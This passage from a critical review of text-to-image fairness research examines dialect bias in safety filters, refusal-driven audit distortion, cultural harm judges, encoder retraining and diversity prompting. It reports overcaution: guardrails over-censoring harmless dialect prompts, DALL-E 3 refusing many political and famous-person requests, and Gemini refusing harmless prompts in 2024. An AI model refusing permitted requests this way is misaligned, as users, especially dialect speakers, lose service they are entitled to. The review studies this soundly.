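| AAE | 43.58 | 0.58 |
| Chicano | 49.75 | 0.38 |
| Indian | 39.71 | 0.50 |
| Singaporean | 42.12 | 0.88 |
| Jamaican | 47.21 | 0.67 |

With PromptGuard, the rate rises by about 20 to 30 percentage points for every dialect, while it stays below 1 percent throughout with Safe Latent Diffusion.

The "over-censorship" rate can include more than censorship because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, similarity also falls when the guardrail damages the picture or changes its style or layout. However, CLIP similarities rarely exceed 0.4, so a loss of 0.1 is large. In the published examples, PromptGuard disrupts the whole scene, so a user who asked for a girl eating pizza doesn't get that picture, whatever the cause. Under a much stricter threshold, a required loss of 0.2, the dialects' rates are still 3.7 to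 7.5 points higher than the rate for SAE.

The cause is less clear. The paper says that PromptGuard "inherits" the over-censorship of text filters, but PromptGuard doesn't classify prompts as harmful or safe. PromptGuard also raised the rate by almost 20 points for Indian English, which NSFW-T flagged about as often as SAE, and by 27 points for Jamaican English, which NSFW-T flagged less often. A simpler explanation is that the added component works badly with any unfamiliar embedding. The typo test could check this, but the paper reports typo results only for the three text filters.

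Safe Latent Diffusion treats dialects equally, but it leaves most harmful pictures harmful. According to one image classifier, 77 to 85 percent of the harmful pictures from SAE prompts remained harmful with it, compared with 7 or 8 percent with PromptGuard. Because it seldom changes a picture, it has few opportunities to treat dialects differently.

### How much dialect data does a filter need?

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to training data that is almost entirely in SAE. To test this, they fine-tuned DistilBERT on their own prompts to create new filters, keeping the number of training prompts fixed and varying the share in SAE. They kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training data or the test data, so a filter couldn't memorize a prompt in one dialect and recognize it in another. They repeated each setup ten times.

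| Share of training data in SAE | Average gap in false positive rate (percentage points) | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 | 68.17% |
| 99.5% | 5.24 | 84.58% |
| 99.0% | 0.12 | 99.54% |
| 98.0% | 0.07 | 99.63% |
| Equal shares for all six varieties | 0.00 | 99.95% |

The gap is the absolute difference from Standard American English (SAE), averaged over the five dialects. A group is one dialect's harmless or harmful prompts. The gap appears only when at least 99.5 percent of the training data is SAE. Including 1 percent dialect prompts in the training set of roughly 4,150, or about eight prompts per dialect, was enough to almost eliminate the gap.

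The test was probably too easy to show that real filters could be fixed with so little effort. The harmless prompts are lists of photographic keywords such as "35mm lens" and "sharp focus," because GPT-5.4 had expanded the captions in that style. The harmful prompts came from another source and, in the published examples, read like ordinary sentences. A filter could therefore separate the two sets by format without learning anything about harm, and accuracies near 100 percent suggest that something like this happened. The dialect prompts in the test also came from the same translator as those in the training data.

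The experiment shows that training only on SAE can produce a gap. By the same measure, NSFW-T's gap averages 11.7 points, almost the same as in the first row. The two gaps may still have different causes, because NSFW-T was trained on Reddit posts and nobody has reported what share of them is in SAE.

The researchers also tested ways to reduce the gap when dialect data is scarce. When 99.5 percent of the training prompts were in SAE, showing the filter the few dialect prompts more often reduced the gap from 5.24 to 3.00 points. Also giving extra weight to the group with the most errors reduced it to 2.93. The researchers recommend the first method because it is simpler and achieves most of the reduction. However, results varied so much between runs that even the drop from 5.24 to 3.00 could be due to chance.

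### A "dialect-agnostic" generator

The paper concludes that the image generator is "largely dialect-agnostic" and that the unfairness enters when the safety tools process the text. Other tests found that image models, including the same Stable Diffusion 1.4, perform much worse when a prompt depends on a dialect word, but those tests measured something different, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

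Kim and colleagues generated pictures without a guardrail and had two image classifiers rate how harmful they were. With one classifier, pictures from harmless prompts in Standard American English scored 1.83, and no dialect changed that by more than 0.58 points. With the other, the largest change was 1.89 points, from a score of 6.67. Dialect therefore doesn't make Stable Diffusion draw noticeably more harmful pictures.

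A harmless picture can still be wrong. If a user asks for a brinjal and gets a tomato, the harm score stays near zero while the match score falls sharply. The harm classifiers would also miss a change in who appears in the picture. "Dialect-agnostic" is accurate only if it means that dialect hardly affects the toxicity of the output. The term is not evidence that the generator serves dialect speakers equally well.

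### How refusals distort an audit

Most audits score only the pictures they receive. If a filter blocks some requests, the average can rise even though users are worse off.

Suppose that, without a filter, 100 dialect prompts would produce 100 pictures with an average match score of 0.60, or 60 points in total. A filter blocks 30 of these pictures, which would have averaged 0.40, or 12 points in total. The other 70 pictures have the remaining 48 points, so they average 0.69. If the auditor counts each blocked picture as zero, the average across all 100 is 0.48.

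The choice matters a great deal for the dialect drop. If the matching SAE prompts average 0.70 and the filter blocks none of them, the same system can have any of three drops:

| What the auditor averages | Dialect score | Dialect drop |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 pictures, without the filter | 0.60 | 14% |
| The 70 delivered pictures | 0.69 | 2% |
| All 100 requests, with blocked ones as zero | 0.48 | 31% |

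The first row describes the image generator, and an outside auditor usually can't calculate it for a commercial system. The middle row makes the system look almost fair, partly because the system blocked so many dialect speakers' prompts. The last row describes the service that users get.

Scoring refusals as zero only makes sense when a high score is good. On a stereotype scale, zero means no stereotype, so a model that refused every prompt would look perfect. For such scales, the auditor can report the refusal rate separately and calculate how stereotyped the missing images would have to be to change the result.

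In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Google's Nano Banana 2 had the lowest stereotype score, 3.16, just ahead of Stable Diffusion 3's 3.22. But it returned no picture for 21.2 percent of requests, mostly for prompts about race, religion and profession, while Stable Diffusion 3 returned a picture for every request. Nano Banana 2 would lose first place if its missing pictures had averaged more than about 3.4. They would have needed to average about 4.7 for it to fall behind GPT Image 2, which scored 3.49 and refused only 0.3 percent of requests. The benchmark therefore gives fairly good evidence that Nano Banana 2 is less stereotyped than GPT Image 2, but can't rank it against Stable Diffusion 3.

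### Which requests do commercial systems refuse?

Refusals often cluster in particular topics. When Rege and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 on 300 cultural items, it returned at least 94 percent of the requested pictures of architecture, celebrations, fashion and food, but 78.5 percent for art and only 33.5 percent for famous people. Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned more than 95 percent in every category. A general restriction on depicting real people could explain most of DALL-E 3's refusals, and such a restriction needn't be culturally biased. But a score for how well DALL-E 3 depicts famous people from different countries would be based on only about a third of the intended pictures.

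Urman and colleagues recorded refusals by country for WORLDVIEW, their set of 8,960 prompts about everyday subjects. They retried each refused prompt several times. Imagen 4 eventually returned a picture for every prompt, GPT Image 1.5 for all but 105 and DALL-E 3 for all but 152.

Those totals are small, but almost all of DALL-E 3's refusals were for prompts about politics. It refused 72 percent of political requests in the set for China, 66 percent for Taiwan, 52 percent in the Ukrainian-language set for Ukraine and 50 percent for Russia, compared with less than 17 percent in the English-language sets. (Each set has only 20 political prompts, and 72 percent of 20 isn't a whole number, so the percentages are probably shares of the pictures requested, five per prompt.) GPT Image 1.5's refusals were spread more evenly across topics, with no more than 20 percent in any topic.

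The four places with the highest DALL-E 3 refusal rates are the two sides of two territorial conflicts, so the filter may have reacted to political sensitivity more than to culture or type of government. The paper describes the most-refused countries as non-Western and often non-democratic, but they include Taiwan, which is a democracy, and Ukraine, which elects its leaders. Urman and colleagues didn't test the cause. Each country's prompts were also in one of its languages, so the language might have contributed.

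These refusals hardly affect the study's main results. Urman and colleagues scored how far each country's rewrites moved from the default, and they left out blocked prompts. Even if DALL-E 3 had blocked all 20 political prompts among the 280 for China, and their rewrites would have scored 0.2 higher than the others, leaving them out would lower China's average by only about 0.014. Refusals would be a serious problem for an audit that covered only politics, because it would be missing most of its pictures for China.

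### When the harm depends on the culture

Equal treatment is harder to define for cultures than for dialects, because the same picture can be harmless in one country and offensive in another. For example, a picture of someone holding up two fingers with the back of the hand facing the camera shows a peace sign in much of the world but an insult in Britain.

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether automatic safety judges recognize cultural differences in what is harmful. The benchmark contains 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary to outsiders but have a documented harmful meaning in one of six world regions. Native speakers confirmed that each one was harmful there. Another 2,648 control prompts describe things that people would recognize as harmful without local knowledge.

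A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, rated each scene from 0 to 10 for a specified type of harm, once without cultural information and once in the role of an anthropologist given a paragraph about the region. The culture-specific scenes averaged 6.92 without the role and 7.74 with it. The controls barely changed, from 6.65 to 6.63, so the role didn't raise ratings for all scenes.

The 0.82-point gap came mainly from political, hateful, religious, violent and sexual content. It was largest for North America (1.25) and smallest for Europe (0.55). Averaged over larger groups, it was 0.85 for Europe and North America and 0.87 for East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East, so a failure to understand non-Western cultures does not fully explain it.

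It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from cultural knowledge, because the instructions for the regional role also told the model to consider coded and culturally specific meanings. The model without the role received no such instruction. In a separate test on East Asian scenes, the researchers kept the role and changed only the knowledge. The average was 7.67 with East Asian knowledge, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with European knowledge. East Asian knowledge clearly beat European knowledge, but it added only 0.22 points over no knowledge. The instruction to look for hidden meanings may account for much of the rest of the gap.

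Other changes to the wording also matter. In a pilot with 120 prompts, the researchers gave both versions of the judge the hint about cultural meanings and told the regional one not to inflate its scores. The gap was 0.59 without those two instructions and −0.10 with them, a slight reversal. A developer might therefore improve an existing judge considerably by adding one sentence, before writing any regional guides.

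The evidence about a real filter is weaker still. Llama Guard 4, an open filter from Meta, blocked 54.4 percent of the culture-specific prompts and 50.5 percent of the controls, so overall it did no worse on culture-specific harm. Jang and colleagues rely instead on the breakdown by type, which shows that the filter blocked only 37.1 percent of the religious prompts.

A judge without cultural context can also overestimate harm. Jang and colleagues rescored an older safety benchmark and found that such a judge gave prompts about health advice an average harm score of 6.8, while three regional judges gave them 3.2 to 4.1. For prompts about legal advice, the judge without context gave an average of 6.2, and the regional judges gave 3.8 to 4.4. A filter based on the first judge's scores would block more requests that the regional judges rated fairly harmless.

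Even the controls in *CuRSE-Bench* are harmful, so it has no false positive rate and can't show how often culturally informed filters would make this mistake. A filter that treated every unfamiliar symbol as a threat could do well on it. The researchers acknowledge a related problem with pictures of Latin American folk saints such as Santa Muerte. The benchmark classes these pictures with crime because some criminals have adopted the saints, but most people who pray to them break no law. A filter tuned to the benchmark could block pictures of shrines to these saints.

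## What reduces the measured bias, and at what cost?

A remedy can improve one measure and worsen another. For example, a safety filter tuned to catch culture-specific harm might block pictures of a saint's shrine. Without any change to the image model, translating dialect prompts recovers about a third of the lost match score, and adding a few dialect examples to a safety filter's training data can nearly close the filter's gap. Removing the English-only filter from the image model's training data helps models recognize landmarks outside the West. Developers can also retrain part of an existing image model, instruct it to show a wider range of people, or add facts about the culture to the prompt.

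### Teaching a text encoder dialect words

Zhou and colleagues retrained only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They kept a frozen copy of the original encoder as a reference ("old" in the formulas below) and adjusted a second copy ("new"). Training minimizes three losses, each measuring how far the new encoder is from a goal.

The dialect loss pulls the embedding of a dialect prompt toward the old embedding of its Standard American English (SAE) equivalent:

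dialect loss = average of [1 − cosine(new(dialect prompt), old(SAE prompt))]

If the embedding of "a man selling brinjal" has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with that of "a man selling eggplant," the loss is 0.30, and training pushes it toward zero. The image generator can already draw eggplants from the old embedding, so it needs no retraining.

On its own, this loss could teach the encoder that a whip is always a car. The ambiguity loss therefore uses prompts in which such words have their SAE meaning, such as "a leather whip on a table," and keeps their embeddings where they were:

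ambiguity loss = average of [1 − cosine(new(prompt), old(prompt))]

To satisfy both losses, the encoder has to use the surrounding words to tell a parked whip from a leather one.

The last loss protects ordinary prompts. The researchers took 1,024 captioned photographs from MS-COCO and compared every caption with every photograph. For each caption, a function called softmax turns the 1,024 cosines into probabilities that add up to 1:

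p(photo j) = exp(cosine with photo j) / Σ exp(cosine with photo k)

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old probabilities:

general loss = average of Σ p_new × log(p_new / p_old)

With only two photographs, if the caption's cosine similarities to them were 0.30 and 0.10 before retraining, the old probabilities would be 0.55 and 0.45. If retraining made the caption equally similar to both, the new probabilities would be 0.50 each and the loss would be about 0.005.

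The table shows VQAScores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, including scores from two attempts to retrain the image generator instead. The first two columns are averages over the five dialects.

| Version | Dialect prompts | Matching SAE prompts | General captions | Ambiguous words in their SAE sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80 | 77.91 | 75.49 | 72.84 |
| Encoder, dialect loss only | 78.02 | 78.22 | 67.14 | 46.30 |
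| Encoder, dialect and general losses | 78.12 | 78.58 | 71.69 | 53.41 |
| Encoder, all three losses | 77.68 | 77.78 | 74.80 | 71.17 |
| Image generator, ordinary fine-tuning | 60.94 | 69.08 | 65.01 | 52.13 |
| Image generator, Diffusion DPO | 63.52 | 68.56 | 63.94 | 50.32 |

Training with all three losses shrinks the dialect drop on these prompts from 25.8 percent to 0.1 percent. The dialect loss produces essentially all of the gain, and the other two prevent most of the damage. The researchers also tried replacing the general loss with a simpler one that kept each caption's embedding close to its old text or image embedding, which left the score for general captions at about 67.

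Protecting the SAE meanings may slightly lower the dialect score for African American English (AAE). That score falls from 75.21 with the dialect loss alone to 72.61 with all three losses, while the Indian and Singaporean scores rise by about two points. Many of the AAE words in the dataset, including "crib" (house), "dough" (money) and "piece" (gun), also have a common SAE meaning, so the losses may conflict more often for AAE.

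The method also worked on two larger models. Stable Diffusion XL's dialect score rose from 62.50 to 85.99, slightly above the 84.43 that the original model scored on SAE prompts. The video model Wan 2.1's dialect score rose from 51.58 to 75.02. Both models' scores for general captions and ambiguous words fell by less than a point. Retraining Stable Diffusion 1.5 took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and retraining Stable Diffusion XL took about an hour on four. The method requires access to the model's weights, so users can't apply it to a commercial service themselves.

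### Why retraining the image generator did worse

In ordinary fine-tuning, the image generator receives the dialect prompt and learns to reproduce a picture that the model generated from the SAE prompt. Diffusion DPO instead trains on pairs of pictures, labeling the one from the SAE prompt as preferred and the one from the dialect prompt as rejected. This makes the generator more likely to produce the preferred picture.

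Both methods leave the text encoder unchanged, so the generator has to learn what to draw using an embedding that may contain little information about the dialect word. After Diffusion DPO, Stable Diffusion sometimes responded to a prompt for a brinjal (eggplant) seller by drawing a seller with purple pastries, or with a purple shirt and other vegetables.

The dialect drop alone would make these methods look much better than they are. Diffusion DPO cut it from 25.8 to 7.4 percent, and the gap between SAE and dialect prompts shrank from 20.1 to 5.0 points. But scores on dialect prompts rose only 5.7 points, while scores on SAE prompts fell 9.4. More than 60 percent of the narrowing therefore came from worse results on SAE prompts.

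### Did the encoder learn a dialect or a word list?

Zhou and colleagues used 80 percent of their dataset for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. They don't say whether they kept all the prompts for a given word in the same split. In the released data, nearly every word shown has six short prompts, such as "a parked whip," "a rental whip" and "an electric whip."

If the researchers split the prompts at random, training and testing almost certainly share words. When one of a word's six prompts is in the test set, and each of the other five has a 0.2 chance of being left out of training, the chance that all five are left out is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. The model would then have trained on "a rental whip" paired with "a rental car" before being tested on "a parked whip." The test of ambiguous words would have the same problem, since the dataset also contains several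 prompts about leather whips.

Memorizing that "brinjal" means eggplant is still useful, because learning vocabulary largely means learning such facts. But the gain may not extend to words outside the list, because the dialect loss provides no information about the meaning of words that never appear in training. The near-perfect result is therefore best read as evidence that an encoder can learn several hundred supplied words. Testing the encoder on words whose prompts were all excluded from training would show whether it learned anything more general.

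The tests are also small. They use a tenth of the data, which is 210 of the 2,100 pairs, or about 42 per dialect, and about 43 of the 432 ambiguous prompts. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which tenth this was. In one passage the scores come from the test set, and in another they come from the validation set, which the researchers had also used to choose the best version of each encoder.

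The score for general captions is an average over only 50 captions, so its standard error would be about 3.5 points if individual caption scores had a standard deviation of 25 points. Using the same captions before and after retraining makes the comparison more precise, but the real loss could still be a few points rather than the measured 0.69. The 50 captions also come from the same MS-COCO collection as the training captions, and the paper doesn't mention keeping the two sets apart.

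The researchers didn't measure how retraining changes the people in the pictures, but they had noticed that in FLUX.1's images, men selling "brinjal" had darker skin and less upscale surroundings than men selling "eggplant." An encoder that encodes the two prompts alike should remove much of that difference. This would weaken the link between dialect and skin tone that Williams and colleagues found, but an Indian user who typed "brinjal" would then get the people the model draws by default for SAE prompts.

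### Google's attempt to widen the default

To change who appears by default, some developers instruct the model to vary the people it draws. The simplest way is to add a word to the prompt, which might turn "a doctor" into "a female doctor" or name a group chosen at random. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this works even when nobody outside the company can change the model. But they call it a superficial patch because the model's associations remain and can show up in images whenever the added words are missing.

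In February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini app generate images of people with its Imagen 2 model, then paused the feature about three weeks later. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the problems. The team had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as someone walking a dog, but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts.

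Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people. In its explanation, Google didn't say whether the tuning changed the prompts or the model itself, so outsiders can't tell which kind of intervention failed.

Google's stated goal was reasonable. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog," or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for, while a request for a dog walker, with no further description, could show anyone. But historical prompts often leave race unstated too, so the system needs enough historical information to distinguish the two kinds of request.

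Later Gemini models draw people again, but not a wide range of them by default. In Balestri's audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew almost only white people. Google had paused a different model, and the audit can't show whether the earlier criticism influenced the newer model's design.

### The factuality tax

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such instructions reduce historical accuracy. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry names a group of participants in a historical event and lists the races or genders in that group. GPT-4o proposed the events and labeled the groups using Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93 percent of the labels correct.

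The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures showing the faces of these participants. They then added one of two instructions from earlier research. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups), and the other said that anyone could have the role irrespective of skin color, race or gender. A classifier assigned each face to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders. Two of the study's measures are

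accuracy = groups correctly shown or correctly left out / all groups

surplus = (groups shown − groups really involved) / all groups

Suppose everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly includes one of the seven groups and correctly leaves out four, so its accuracy is 5/7, or 71 percent. It wrongly includes the other two, so the surplus is 2/7, or 29 percent.

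These are DALL-E 3's results for race, in percent:

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.90 | 18.98 |
| "Diverse groups" instruction | 56.63 | 28.44 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 68.55 | 14.95 |
| "Irrespective of" instruction | 56.39 | 31.01 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 69.46 | 14.40 |

DALL-E 3 showed about 1.3 racial groups too many per picture without any instruction, and the instructions raised that to between 2.0 and 2.2. Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy fell less, from 63.70 percent to 60.79 or 58.56 percent.

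The method probably explains part of the baseline errors. The researchers used the default settings of OpenAI's API, so prompt revision may have added instructions about diversity from the start. The classifier can also record a group that isn't in a crowd if it misjudges a single face. Both problems affect the absolute scores more than the direction of the change.

The paper's main figure is a 181.66 percent increase in divergence from real diversity levels, which matches the average of DALL-E 3's increases for race (57 percent) and gender (307 percent). The gender increase is so large because the surplus started at only 5.22 percent. One of DALL-E 3's gender results is identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures. This looks like a copying error, although DALL-E 3 produced a similar result under the other instruction.

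To recover the lost accuracy, Wan and colleagues had a language model supplement the prompt with facts about who took part, either from its own memory or from Wikipedia. With retrieval, racial accuracy rose higher than it had been without any diversity instruction. Step-by-step reasoning without an added source of facts also recovered most of the loss, bringing accuracy to 64.81 and 62.92 percent for the two instructions.

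The paper describes this remedy as preserving diversity, but the benchmark can't show whether the model would still draw a range of people for "a doctor." All 756 entries concern historical events, where adding groups is usually a mistake. An audit would need both neutral and historical prompts to test this. No such audit of the leading generators of 2026 appears to have been published.

### Describing unfamiliar objects

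The most thorough recent test of a way to improve cultural faithfulness appears to be in *Culture-TRIP*. The method retrieves text about the object in the prompt, such as a hangari (a Korean earthenware jar), from Wikipedia and, if that isn't enough, from the wider web. A language model then refines the prompt.

The researchers chose 25 objects or customs from each of eight countries and generated pictures of them with Stable Diffusion 2. Sixty-six people ranked four pictures at a time, each made from a different version of the prompt. These people came from the relevant country or had at least three years' experience of its culture. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best, 4 is worst and random ordering would give 2.5.

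| Question | Original prompt | With raw retrieved text | Refined for cultural context | Refined for context and visual details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural representation | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.56 | 2.18 |
| Naturalness of the object | 2.76 | 2.69 | 2.38 | 2.18 |
| Offensiveness (1 = least offensive) | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.46 | 2.13 |
| Match with the description | 2.53 | 2.66 | 2.51 | 2.30 |

Visual details seem to matter most for cultural representation. Refining the prompt for background and purpose did no better on this measure than pasting in the raw text. Adding color, shape and comparable objects to the refinement improved the average rank from 2.56 to 2.18. This makes sense because a generator can draw a jar's color and shape more easily than the history of fermentation.

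Raw text made the pictures match their descriptions less well. According to the paper, this version did worse than the original prompt overall but ranked better on the other three questions.

The paper reports that the full method's ratings for cultural alignment were 18.84 percent higher on average. That figure is the improvement in average rank, from 2.71 to 2.20, across all four questions, including offensiveness. It doesn't measure how much more accurate the pictures were, since one of four bad pictures would still rank first. In direct comparisons, the refined prompt beat the original 61 percent of the time, but the original was still better in more than a third of cases.

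VIEScore, the automatic score based on GPT-4o, rose only from 0.71 to 0.74. The human rankings are better evidence because VIEScore correlates only weakly with people's judgments of cultural content.

The survey didn't measure variety. A prompt that always describes the same jar could improve each picture while making the set more uniform. Prompt rewriting put snow and chalets into so many Swiss scenes in the same way. The researchers also tested only Stable Diffusion 2, a 2022 model. The gains were larger for unfamiliar objects than for common ones, so they may be smaller with newer models, which may already draw more of these objects well.

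### Changing the weights or editing the picture

Developers can instead fine-tune the model on pictures that people have selected for a culture. *SCoFT* (2024) introduced a method for this and a dataset covering nine cultural categories in five countries. Fine-tuning can teach a model what a hangari looks like without lengthening every prompt, but *Culture-TRIP* criticizes the time and money needed to collect the pictures. Developers would also need to check that fine-tuning on five countries hadn't made the model worse at depicting others, just as the retrained encoder needed a test on ordinary captions.

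Malakouti and colleagues tried correcting finished pictures instead. Their evaluation method lists what is missing, wrong or exaggerated in a picture, and they gave those lists as editing instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. For "elephant ant man," the Indonesian hand game, the model removed the elephants and reduced the batik clothing but kept the players standing close together. For a South African gumboot dance, the method listed fur leggings as an error.

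These instructions are much more specific than a request to make a wedding look Korean, the kind that Seo, Choi and colleagues repeated five times with poor results. Naming a particular fault might avoid some of that damage. But the paper shows only four edits, which it describes as preliminary, and gives no scores from before and after. The method's faithfulness score would be a poor test because it uses the same lists that the editor's instructions come from. People from Indonesia and South Africa would need to rate the original and edited pictures without knowing which was which.
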